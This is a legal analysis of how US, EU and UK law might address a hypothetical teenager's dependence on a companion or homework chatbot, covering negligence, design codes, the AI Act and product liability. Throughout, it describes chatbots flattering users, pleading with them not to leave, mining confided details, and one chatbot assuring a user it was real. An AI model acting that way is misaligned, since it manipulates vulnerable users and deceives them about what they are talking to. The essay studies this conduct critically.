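In a California negligence case, the company owes all of the treatment and schooling costs except Dana's 10%, and can try to recover her father's share from him. It owes only 60% of the award for suffering. In Florida, it owes 60% of both. Florida also bars most negligence claims by anyone more than half at fault, so if the jury had assigned Dana 55% of the fault, she would get nothing there, though she would still recover a reduced award in California.

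It seems harsh to blame a 15-year-old for not resisting something designed to be hard to resist. Juries judge children by what is reasonable for their age, which should keep Dana's share of the fault small. Some courts also refuse to count a suicidal patient's act as fault when a hospital had a duty to prevent it. A plaintiff could ask for the same treatment if the chatbot had detected the danger.

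### Chat logs as evidence

A chat log records what the user confided, what the chatbot replied and when. Social media records show what a platform displayed and for how long, but a court usually has to guess the user's state of mind from them. Dana's log could show whether she stopped mentioning her friends before or after the chatbot began asking for more of her time. It could also show how often she tried to say goodnight and how much longer she stayed after each reply.

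The company's own data could show how a feature affects users in general, which no single log can. Technology companies routinely run randomised tests of their features. If a chatbot maker tested a warmer persona this way and found that teenagers stayed up later with it, the plaintiff would have good evidence that the persona keeps teenagers up. That evidence would come much closer to proving general causation than the published surveys do, but it wouldn't prove that Dana was one of the teenagers affected.

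Chat logs can also mislead. Adam's log shows that he told ChatGPT people had ignored him, but it doesn't show whether they had. Users also role-play, and a lawyer can quote the worst ten lines out of thousands. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complains that the Raines quoted selectively and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal, which keeps them from the public. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

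To sue, a user may have to give the company's lawyers her most personal conversations, including what she said about her friends and parents. Proving a pattern may require other people's chats as well. In a copyright case brought by newspapers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Removing names may not disguise someone who has described her school, her family and her illness. Courts can limit who reads the material, but some injured users will probably still decide not to sue, to protect their privacy.

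### Dependence without a diagnosed injury

As described, Dana has no diagnosis, and proving that the chatbot caused the harm may not be enough. Florida generally compensates negligently caused distress only if there was a physical impact or the distress shows itself in physical injury. California's rule is less strict. In *Molien v. Kaiser* (1980), its Supreme Court let a man with no physical injury sue over a doctor's mistaken diagnosis of syphilis in his wife, which had helped to break up their marriage. But the distress must be serious, and later cases require that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty arising from the law or from their relationship.

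The third *Restatement of Torts* offers Dana a better argument. It supports claims for serious emotional harm when someone is careless in an activity or relationship especially likely to cause such harm. The traditional examples are mishandling a corpse and wrongly announcing a death. Selling a simulated friendship arguably belongs on the list, since emotional harm is its most obvious risk. No court seems to have accepted this argument for a chatbot.

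In *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*, Futrelle (2026) takes the K.G.M. verdict as proof that psychological harm from addictive design counts as a personal injury. However, the verdict shows only that one jury accepted this, for a plaintiff who had anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts.

It is also unclear how much Dana could prove without a doctor. At a hearing in October 2025, a lawyer for the social media companies argued that only an expert can establish the medical cause of an injury. Kuhl asked where the line fell between distressed people who see a professional and those who don't. Dana can describe her lost sleep and unhappiness, but if she had to pay an expert to explain their cause, the case could easily cost more than it was worth.

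Her lost friendships are even harder to value in money. The law compensates some people for losing a spouse's company, but generally not a teenager for drifting away from her friends. A few states still let a spouse sue an outsider who broke up the marriage, and Simpson expects such suits over chatbot partners. The damages would go to the spouse who was left, not to the user who had become dependent.

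## Do age-appropriate design codes and addictive-feed laws cover chatbots?

Proof of injury is the weakest part of Dana's case, but it matters less when officials enforce rules on online design. Age-appropriate design codes usually cover a chatbot like hers because they apply to any online service that children are likely to use. Addictive-feed laws apply to services that rank other people's posts, so they usually don't cover it. Most duties in the design codes concern personal data, though, so they limit what a chatbot remembers about users more than how it flatters them or pleads with them to stay. A federal appeals court has also blocked the clauses of California's 2022 code most relevant to Dana's situation.

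### Britain's Children's Code

The American codes are modelled on Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's Code. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, wrote it and has expected companies to follow it since September 2021. It covers online services that under-18s are likely to use, even if the company aims them at adults, and that definition doesn't exclude chatbots. Online counselling services for children are exempt, but general well-being apps aren't, so describing a companion app as supportive wouldn't be enough to exempt it.

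The code has 15 standards. These are the most relevant to Dana:

- **Best interests.** The company must make children's best interests a primary consideration when it designs the service.
- **Defaults.** Privacy settings must start high. Profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone is like or will do, must start switched off unless the company has a compelling reason.
- **Nudges.** The company must not use design tricks to get children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy settings.
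- **Detrimental use.** The company must not use children's data in ways that evidence or official advice shows to be bad for their well-being.

The ICO's standard on nudges is too narrow to cover a chatbot that begs a child to stay, because the chatbot isn't asking the child to change a privacy setting. The standard on detrimental use of data is more likely to apply, since the ICO's guidance on it discusses features that use children's data to keep them engaged. But it applies only if the company uses the child's data, and the evidence that companion chatbots harm children is still weak.

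The ICO takes the code into account when deciding whether a company has broken data protection law. Fines are for breaking that law, not the code itself, and can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same law lets individuals claim compensation for distress, so if Dana were British, she wouldn't need a diagnosis, but she would have to show that an unlawful use of her data caused the distress.

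The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has already investigated a chatbot under data protection law. In 2023, Snap added a chatbot called My AI to Snapchat, which many teenagers use. That October, the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks to users, including those aged 13 to 17. Snap produced a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a fine. British data protection law can therefore apply to a one-to-one chatbot, but the ICO examined Snap's risk assessment, not how warmly My AI talked to teenagers.

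The code's own effect is harder to establish. Shortly before the 2021 deadline, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for under-18s, TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late at night, and Instagram began making younger teenagers' new accounts private. The timing suggests that the code helped, but American legislators were also pressing these companies then. The ICO's £12.7 million fine against TikTok in 2023 is poor evidence of the code's effect, because it concerned conduct from before the code applied.

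### NetChoice v. Bonta

California's legislature unanimously passed its own code in 2022, drawing on the British one, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2246* (2026). NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the act took effect, and a district judge blocked all of it. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit lifted most of that order but continued to block an important requirement that companies report on the risks their services posed to children, including exposure to harmful content, and then reduce those risks. The court thought this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about content. The district judge then blocked the whole act again, and the case went back to the Ninth Circuit.

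In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit again lifted most of the order in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole and not just its application to one company. To win on free speech grounds, it had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones.

The judges rejected NetChoice's argument that a company can't tell whether children are likely to use its service without examining the content. The act lists six indicators, including audience data, advertisements marketed to children, and cartoons or celebrities that appeal to them, and the judges read the act as requiring only one. A ride-hailing app, for example, could qualify on its audience data alone. NetChoice had focused on companies that publish content and hadn't shown how the act would work for other companies. A requirement to estimate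 users' ages also survived for the time being, partly because a company can avoid it by giving every user the protections meant for children.

But the judges kept the block on two sets of clauses because the wording was too vague. The first limited how companies could use children's data, including a ban on uses that a company had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. The second banned dark patterns, meaning interfaces that substantially impair a user's choice, when they led a child to do something materially detrimental.

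The opinion gives "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings" as examples of harms that a company couldn't confidently classify. Dana's lawyers would list at least sleep loss. A company with millions of young users could also have broken the rule because of one child's reaction. Some of the data clauses allowed exceptions in children's "best interests", and the state argued that family courts already apply that test. But a family judge considers one child's circumstances, while a company would have to apply the test in advance to every child who might use its service.

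This ruling is a serious setback for cases about dependence, but legislators can fix vague wording. The district judge had found that a facial First Amendment challenge to these same clauses would probably fail, so clearer versions might survive. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026), who filed a brief supporting the code, takes an optimistic view of the court's recent decisions. That optimism is reasonable up to a point, but the judges held only that NetChoice hadn't yet shown the rest of the act was invalid, not that it was constitutional.

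Many of the provisions that are no longer blocked took effect on April 3, according to the law firm Wiley's *April 3 Update* (2026). They will apply for less than nine months because California has since replaced the act.

### California's replacement and the codes in other states

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the replacement, AB 2246, on September 10, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246* (2026) describes the bill as copying parts of the old act without the provisions that federal courts had found unconstitutional. In the enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, the dark-pattern clause covers only designs that lead children to give up data or privacy and omits the old act's language about other actions that harm a child's well-being.

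The new act also requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child". The duty depends on how the product would affect an ordinary child. This addresses the objection that one unusual reaction could make a company liable, but it weakens protection for vulnerable users.

Dana's unhappiness may not be severe enough to count. A prosecutor might have a stronger case under a separate duty to prevent foreseeable physical harm. That harm needn't be severe, but a court would have to accept that months of lost sleep are physical harm.

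The attorney general or another public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost a company up to $50 million. Dana can't sue under the act or base a suit under another law on a violation of it. However, she can cancel a contract term if she agreed to it because of a design feature. That might free her from an arbitration clause that the app's sign-up screen made easy to miss.

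Maryland, Nebraska and Vermont also have codes. Maryland's took effect in October 2024, and NetChoice sued over it in 2025. Nebraska's start date is January 1, 2026, and Vermont's is January 1, 2027. Holland & Knight (2026) warn that terms the Ninth Circuit found vague also appear in other states' codes. The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't bind federal courts in these three states, but judges there may find its reasoning persuasive. Many recent child-safety laws face First Amendment challenges, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*.

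Vermont's code fits Dana's situation best. It requires companies to avoid foreseeable compulsive use by minors, which it defines as repetitive use that materially disrupts activities such as sleeping, learning or communicating. This definition is much more precise than "well-being" and describes what happened to her fairly well. However, under the code, the content a minor views can't establish compulsive use. A chatbot's maker would argue that the chatbot's replies are content, which again raises the problem of separating design from words.

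### What makes a feed "addictive"

New York passed its addictive-feed law, the SAFE for Kids Act, in 2024, and California followed later that year with SB 976, as the Associated Press' *California governor signs law to protect children from social media addiction* reported. Both laws require platforms to get a parent's consent before giving a minor an addictive feed.

The definition of an addictive feed depends on how a service chooses what to show, not on whether people become addicted. A feed counts if it displays several pieces of media that users made or shared, and the service selects or ranks them using information about the viewer. A chronological list of posts from accounts that a teenager chose to follow generally falls outside the definition, no matter how long she spends reading it.

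New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. Under the rules, a platform's age checks may mistake no more than 2% of 14- and 15-year-olds for adults, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*.

California's addictive-feed law is partly in force. In December 2024, a district judge blocked its limits on notifications at night and during school hours. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), a different case from the one about the design code, the Ninth Circuit refused to block the restrictions on feeds but blocked a rule that hid like counts from minors by default. The court left the challenge to the law's age checks for later because those don't start until 2027.

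Meta, Google and TikTok have also challenged SB 976. In August 2026, a district judge ruled that the addictive design of their feeds wasn't protected speech, according to *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* by EPIC, which had filed a brief supporting the state. In *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) argues on behalf of EFF that the law stops teenagers from receiving posts other people wanted to share.

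### California's 2026 law and the suits against it

AB 2246 was one of 13 bills on children's online safety that Newsom signed on the same day, according to CalMatters' *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). The 13 also included new rules for companion chatbots. The main social media measure, AB 1709, goes further than SB 976 by banning addictive features for under-16s even with parental consent.

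The enacted text of California's AB 1709 names two addictive features, an addictive feed and autoplay (GovBuddy, *AB 1709*, 2026). An April version also gave notifications and endless scrolling as examples (California Assembly, *AB 1709*, 2026). Platforms must either remove the addictive features from under-16s' accounts or delete the accounts. The penalty is up to $25,000 per affected minor for a negligent violation and up to $50,000 for a knowing one.

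Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate suits in early November to block California's AB 1709 (Bonk, 2026, *Google, Meta and TikTok are all suing California to block social media*). The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The companies rely on the First Amendment and Section 230 (Ortutay, 2026, *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children*). TikTok compares its feed to the way bookstores and television networks choose what to offer. The comparison would suit a chatbot less well, because a chatbot can write new messages to a user who is trying to leave, rather than only choosing among existing works.

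Even if the companies win, AB 2246 will remain in force unless someone successfully challenges it too. AB 2246 matters more for Dana because AB 1709 probably doesn't cover her chatbot.

### The texts applied to a companion chatbot

The table assumes a chatbot that many children use and that has no social feed.

| Law | Trigger | Does a one-to-one chatbot meet it? | What could touch memory, flattery or pleas to stay |
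|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Children's Code | Under-18s are likely to use the service | Yes | Memory: limits on profiling and keeping data. Flattery and pleas: only if they use the child's data harmfully |
| California's 2022 code, until the end of 2026 | Under-18s are likely to use the service | Yes, if the company is large enough | Clauses on harmful data use and dark patterns, both blocked |
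| California's AB 2246, from 2027 | Under-18s are likely to use the service | Yes, if the company is large enough | Memory: limits on profiling and keeping data. Flattery and pleas: duty to prevent severe psychological harm |
| Maryland's code | Under-18s are reasonably likely to use the service | Yes, if the company is large enough | Memory: limits on profiling and on data use against children's best interests |
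| Nebraska's code | A large online service has users it knows are minors | Usually | Memory: data limits. Pleas: possibly the required tools for limiting features that prolong use |
| Vermont's code, from 2027 | Minors are reasonably likely to use the service | Usually | All three: duty to avoid foreseeable compulsive use, though content can't establish it |
| California's SB 976 | Personalised feed of users' posts | No | Nothing |
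| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Personalised feed of users' posts | No | Nothing |
| California's AB 1709, from 2027 | Personalised feed of users' posts, or autoplay | Usually not | Nothing, unless the attorney general adds a feature |

California's codes would have covered Character.AI because it offered cartoon characters and celebrities and because many of its users had said they were under 18. They would cover a homework assistant because of its audience. The assistant's maker will also find it harder to say that it didn't know Dana's age, because from 2027 a separate California law will require phones and computers to collect the user's age and send an age bracket to apps that request it. The law firm Orrick explains that app developers must request this signal and that it gives them "actual knowledge" of the user's age. The signal will be wrong if the person setting up the device enters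 the wrong age.

If Dana's chatbot stores the fact that she dropped choir and uses it to predict what will interest her, that is probably profiling under AB 2246. The company must leave profiling off by default unless it has safeguards and can show that the profiling either improves her safety, privacy or education or is necessary for a feature with which she is "actively and knowingly engaged". The maker of a companion app could plausibly argue that remembering her life is that feature. The maker of a homework assistant would find this harder to argue, because the assistant can explain a chemical equation without knowing about choir. The rule may therefore restrict homework assistants more than companion apps.

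AB 2246 also bars a company from using a child's data for a new purpose, such as studying Dana's chats to make the next model harder to stop using. But it makes an exception for "measurement, auditing, and system improvement", and a company would presumably describe a more engaging model as an improvement.

A chatbot can tell every user that their question is brilliant without using personal data, so the act's data clauses don't cover ordinary flattery. They might cover a compliment based on insecurities the user had confided weeks earlier. The duty to prevent severe psychological harm could cover both, but under the act, this duty doesn't require companies to restrict lawful speech. The attorney general would therefore have to argue either that the flattery isn't protected speech or that the company could reduce the harm without changing what the chatbot says, perhaps by limiting session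 length.

When Dana says goodnight and the chatbot tries to keep her talking by asking about her old school, it invites her to disclose more personal information. An official could call this a dark pattern that draws out more data than the service needs. The company would reply that a question in a chat isn't a "user interface", although the conversation is most of a chatbot's interface. If the chatbot only says that it will miss her, it seeks no data and the dark-pattern clause doesn't apply. The blocked clause in the 2022 act might have covered both replies.

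The text Dana's chatbot shows her isn't a feed under AB 1709 because no other user wrote it. The company's model can't count as a user, since AB 1709 defines a user as a "natural person". Autoplay is a separate trigger that doesn't mention users' posts, but a written reply to Dana's message doesn't play automatically in any ordinary sense. California's new warning law for social media uses the same definition of a feed, so Dana wouldn't see its daily health warning either.

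Some companion apps have feeds, including Character.AI, which added one in 2025. A personalised feed of user-made characters and scenes could bring an app within SB 976 and AB 1709 if the feed is a significant part of the service. The company would then have to change or remove the feed for younger users, but it could leave the conversations unchanged.

California's attorney general could extend AB 1709 to chatbots without a new statute. The act lets the attorney general designate additional addictive features by regulation and adjust which platforms it covers. A chatbot's pleas for the user to stay are an obvious candidate, but they would have to fit the act's general description, "psychologically exploitative features intended to maximize engagement that foreseeably lead to compulsive use". De Freitas and colleagues showed that such pleas can prolong a conversation by a minute or so, which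 falls well short of compulsive use. Intent is also hard to prove if the pleas are a by-product of training. Because the legislature's findings are mainly about social media, a chatbot maker would probably argue that such a regulation went beyond what the act allows.

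## Do European Union and British rules cover chatbots?

EU and British rules cover chatbots in part, but none of them outright forbids a company to foster dependence. The EU's AI Act bans manipulation that causes significant harm, and a revised Product Liability Directive covers defective software that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Both require more serious harm than Dana can easily show. The main platform laws are the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. Their drafters had shared posts and web searches in mind, so a chatbot that only talks to one person can fall outside both. Consumer and data-protection law don't have this gap, and Italy's data regulator has already fined the maker of Replika.

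### When is a chatbot an online platform?

Suppose Dana lives in Lisbon. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, places its main design rules on "online platforms". A platform stores information that users provide and, at their request, disseminates it to the public, meaning a potentially unlimited number of people. Dana's messages go only to a chatbot, so her chat fails this test for much the same reason an email does. The chatbot's replies fit the definition even less, because no user provided them.

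Sharing features can bring a chatbot service under the Digital Services Act's rules for online platforms. On Character.AI, users write characters and publish them for anyone to talk to, which looks like dissemination to the public. That probably makes the service a platform, but it's less clear whether the platform rules also cover a private chat with a published character. A regulator could argue that the chat window is part of the platform's interface, because the act defines an online interface as any software, including apps. The company could answer that the conversation itself is not disseminated to the public.

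If the rules apply, Article 25 is the closest to Dana's complaint. It bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission may issue guidance on practices such as repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made, and a companion that pleads with someone who has said goodbye does something similar. But Article 25 doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data-protection law already covers, so it may have little effect here.

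Article 28 requires platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. In non-binding guidelines from July 2025, the Commission recommends that platforms not switch chatbots on automatically for minors or encourage minors to use them. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets are generally exempt from both articles, and small companies make many of the companion apps.

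The DSA can also cover a chatbot that is built into a larger service. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reports that the Commission believes the act could cover large AI models built into a service already designated for the strictest tier of duties. The Commission acted on a similar view in January 2026, when it opened an investigation into X over Grok, its built-in chatbot. That investigation concerned sexualised images, not users' attachment to Grok.

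### What ChatGPT's designation covers

The strictest tier of the Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT became the first generative AI service in that tier on August 31, 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. None of the other designated services is a dedicated companion app.

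The European Commission has designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being among the risks that designated companies must assess and reduce. The DSA's preamble also mentions interface designs that may stimulate behavioural addictions. In February 2026, the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had breached the same duties with addictive features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. A final decision of that kind can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

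However, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and Articles 25 and 28 apply only to platforms. The designation requires OpenAI to study how ChatGPT affects minors but doesn't put ChatGPT under the ban on manipulative interfaces.

It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of EU users of ChatGPT's search at 159.1 million but note that most people experience ChatGPT as a chat that doesn't necessarily search the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision doesn't appear to separate search from chat. When the Commission earlier designated Snapchat, also a hybrid service, it included the social network but not private messages. But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine say the chat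 function is arguably one.

The case for including the chat seems stronger here than it was for Snapchat. Dana might ask why her equation doesn't balance, get an answer based on a web search, and then tell the same chatbot in the same window that she has dropped choir. An assessment that covered only the first exchange would miss most of her conversation that evening. If the Commission accepts this argument, OpenAI will have to examine whether conversations with its chatbot make minors dependent, and act if they do.

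The designation could also improve the evidence. Approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks and check whether its safeguards work. They might learn what happened to heavy users over a year, which the published surveys can't show well. Anyone harmed by a breach of the DSA can also seek compensation, though the usual problems of proof remain.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

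The AI Act covers chatbots whether or not they publish or search anything. Its bans on harmful manipulation, in Article 5, have applied since February 2025. Breaking them can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small company. To prove unlawful manipulation, a regulator must show four things:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
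2. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore takes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

The word "purposefully" may not exclude flattery that arises as a by-product of training, as it often does. The act's preamble makes clear that the company needn't have intended the harm. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines go further and accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from human feedback, without anyone intending it to. Courts don't have to follow the guidelines, however, and a judge could read the word more strictly.

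A regulator could use De Freitas and colleagues' experiment for the second and third elements. Its results on pleas to stay are good evidence that users took a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, but weaker evidence of a material distortion, because the extra time was only a minute or so. Dana's case would depend on what happened over two months of late nights.

Significant harm is the hardest element to prove. The preamble includes psychological harm and harm that accumulates over time, which fits dependence well. The regulator can act before an injury occurs if one is reasonably likely, but someone still has to show that likelihood, and the studies of longer use haven't yet done so. Months of lost sleep might count as significant for a 15-year-old, but a regulator would probably prefer to start with a case involving self-harm.

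A second ban in Article 5 may be easier to apply in Dana's case. It covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The regulator must still prove material distortion and significant harm, but doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique or an impaired decision. Dana qualifies because of her age, and an adult with a long-term mental illness may qualify because of disability.

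A lonely adult probably doesn't qualify. The Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness in principle from the "social or economic situation" part, because anyone can experience it. This is a reasonable reading of the words, but loneliness is one of the most common reasons people turn to a companion chatbot. A lonely widower would have to rely on the general ban on manipulation.

The guidelines describe a companion chatbot app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to create attachment and addiction-like behaviour, and warn that it could cause significant harm. No regulator appears to have penalised a companion chatbot's maker on this basis yet. Dana could complain to the national authority that enforces the act, and a qualified consumer group could ask a court to stop the practice, but the act itself doesn't give her a claim for damages.

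### The duty to disclose an AI

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Companies must give this notice no later than the first interaction. They can omit it if the fact would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, although under the preamble they should consider users who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

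The notice would do little for Dana, and unlike New York's law, the AI Act doesn't require the company to repeat it. It could matter more to someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, because a Meta chatbot assured him that it was real. A company that gave the notice on the first day but then let the chatbot deny being an AI would struggle to argue that it had complied, and the denials might count as a deceptive technique under Article 5.

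Amendments agreed in 2026, which began as the Commission's "digital omnibus" proposal of November 2025, delay other parts of the AI Act. They postpone the detailed requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later and give some existing services more time to mark AI-generated content. They don't postpone the bans on manipulation or the chatbot notice. The delay makes little difference to most companions, because companionship isn't on the list of high-risk uses, although a companion that infers emotions from a user's voice or face could count as high-risk.

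### Suing under the revised Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, while American courts are still arguing about whether it is one. The directive's preamble includes AI systems and software used over the internet, so it doesn't matter that Dana's chatbot runs on a distant server. A free app can count if a company supplies it commercially. Liability is strict, and a company can't exclude it by stating in its terms that people use the chatbot at their own risk.

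The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under national laws based on the 1985 directive, which didn't mention software. But a company may not be able to rely on an old release date for long, because the preamble to the new rules treats a product that is substantially modified by an update as new from the date of that update. Replacing the underlying model might count as a substantial modification, while a routine bug fix wouldn't.

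Dana would also need to show harm that the directive covers, which is death or personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The preamble describes harm that a doctor has certified, that affects the person's general health and that could require treatment. It refers to the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which includes depression and insomnia but not chatbot dependence. A doctor's diagnosis of insomnia might therefore give Dana a claim even without the physical impact that Florida generally requires, but she couldn't use the directive to recover for two lost friendships.

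A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how people will foreseeably use the product, how it may change as it learns, and the needs of the group it is meant for. Unlike many American states, the directive doesn't require the plaintiff to propose an alternative design.

The directive's rules on evidence may help Dana most. In many European countries, people who sue can get far fewer of the other side's documents than Americans can. Under the directive, if Dana presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of how long teenagers stay after saying goodnight, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective.

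A court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If Dana proved a breach of the AI Act's ban on manipulation, she might therefore not have to prove the defect separately. Once she proves a defect, the court must presume that it caused her harm if the harm is "typically consistent" with that kind of defect. This presumption is of limited use because nobody has established what harm typically follows from a chatbot's flattery.

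If the company discloses everything, but its training method is too complex for Dana's expert to prove that the app was defective or that it caused her harm, she needs to show only that the unproven point is likely. The court must then presume it. This helps plaintiffs a great deal in countries such as Germany, where judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact. The company can still rebut any of these presumptions, perhaps with evidence that Dana slept just as badly before she had the app.

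Claims about a chatbot's words remain difficult because the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, giving e-books and media files as examples. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the court held that inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company will compare its replies to the column. Dana's lawyers can answer that their complaint concerns a pattern of behaviour rather than any one piece of advice. The directive doesn't settle this, so European judges may face the same argument about design and content that Judge Conway faced in Florida.

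The 27 member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's Product Liability Act. If Dana's country misses the deadline, she can't sue under the directive itself, because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. But a court would have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as it could, and she might have a claim against the state for the delay.

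The Commission also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Negligence claims against chatbot makers therefore still depend on each country's law.

### Vulnerable consumers and the Digital Fairness Act

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, applies to almost any business that deals with consumers. It bans misleading claims, so an official could challenge the website's claim that Dana's app was safe for teenagers. It also bans aggressive practices, including undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power over consumers to pressure them.

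Authorities ordinarily judge a practice by its effect on an average consumer. But if a company can foresee that the practice will distort the choices of a clearly identifiable group who are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, authorities judge it by its effect on an average member of that group. For Dana, that would be an average teenager. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission treats age, infirmity and credulity as examples, so this directive may protect lonely adults whom the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities leaves out.

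The practice must also affect a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy something, keep it or cancel it. A companion that tells a paying user it will be heartbroken if she cancels is an easy case. The directive explicitly bans telling customers that the trader's job or livelihood is in danger unless they buy. A plea from a free chatbot at bedtime is harder to classify because Dana isn't buying anything. Under the Commission's guidance, which is also not binding, continuing to scroll through a feed is a transactional decision, and continuing to chat is much the same.

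National authorities enforce these rules, and since 2022 consumers harmed by an unfair practice have also had a right to remedies such as compensation or ending the contract. The directive's breadth helps Dana but makes the outcome hard to predict. A company can't easily tell how much warmth an authority would consider undue influence.

The Commission plans a Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive design and manipulative interfaces more specifically. It scheduled the proposal for the end of 2026. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions. Parliament and the member states usually take a year or more to agree on a law of this size, and companies then get time to prepare, so Dana would probably be an adult before the act could help her.

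### Italy's case against Replika

European regulators have so far done more about companion chatbots through data-protection law than through any of the newer acts. In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Luka said the app was for adults, but users had to give only a name, an email address and a gender to open an account. The Garante was worried about unsuitable replies to children and the risk to emotionally fragile people.

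The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data by the time of the order, had given users an inadequate privacy notice, and had lacked a working way to keep children out. It also found the age checks that Luka added later deficient, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained its model.

Regulators can act quickly under this law because they don't have to prove that the app injured anyone. They can also apply it to private chats, since an app can't store details of a user's life without processing her data. But the violations concerned data and age checks, so Luka could correct all of them and still offer adults a companion that was just as hard to leave.

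A sudden intervention can itself cause harm. Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika around the time of the Garante's first order, and some users described the change as losing a partner. Regulators who believe people are dependent on a product have reason to consider how those people will cope when it changes suddenly.

Unlike product liability law, EU data-protection law allows compensation for distress without a diagnosis, and the Court of Justice has rejected any minimum level of seriousness for the harm. Dana would still have to prove that she suffered real harm and that the unlawful use of her data caused it. If the company had used her data lawfully, she would have no claim under this law, however dependent she had become.

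### Which chatbots does Britain's Online Safety Act cover?

If Dana lived in Leeds, none of the EU's newer laws would protect her in the same way, though Britain's Children's Code would limit how the company used her data. Britain's main online-safety law is the Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces. According to Ofcom's guidance, *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the act covers a chatbot if it is part of a service on which users share content with each other, if it searches more than one website or database, or if it can generate pornography.

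The act therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, answers only from its own model and can't produce pornography. Ministers have called the act's application to generative AI "uneven" and confirmed that such chatbots "remain unregulated" under it (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*).

The Online Safety Act probably covers Character.AI because its users share characters. Ofcom wrote to online services about chatbots in late 2024 after several distressing incidents, and Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* lists the death of Megan Garcia's son among them. A homework assistant that searches the web probably counts as a search service, which the act also covers. But Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) notes that images and videos a chatbot makes without searching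 the internet are generally outside the act unless they are pornographic. If the same applies to text, the act might cover the assistant's answer about oxygen but not its question about Dana's old school.

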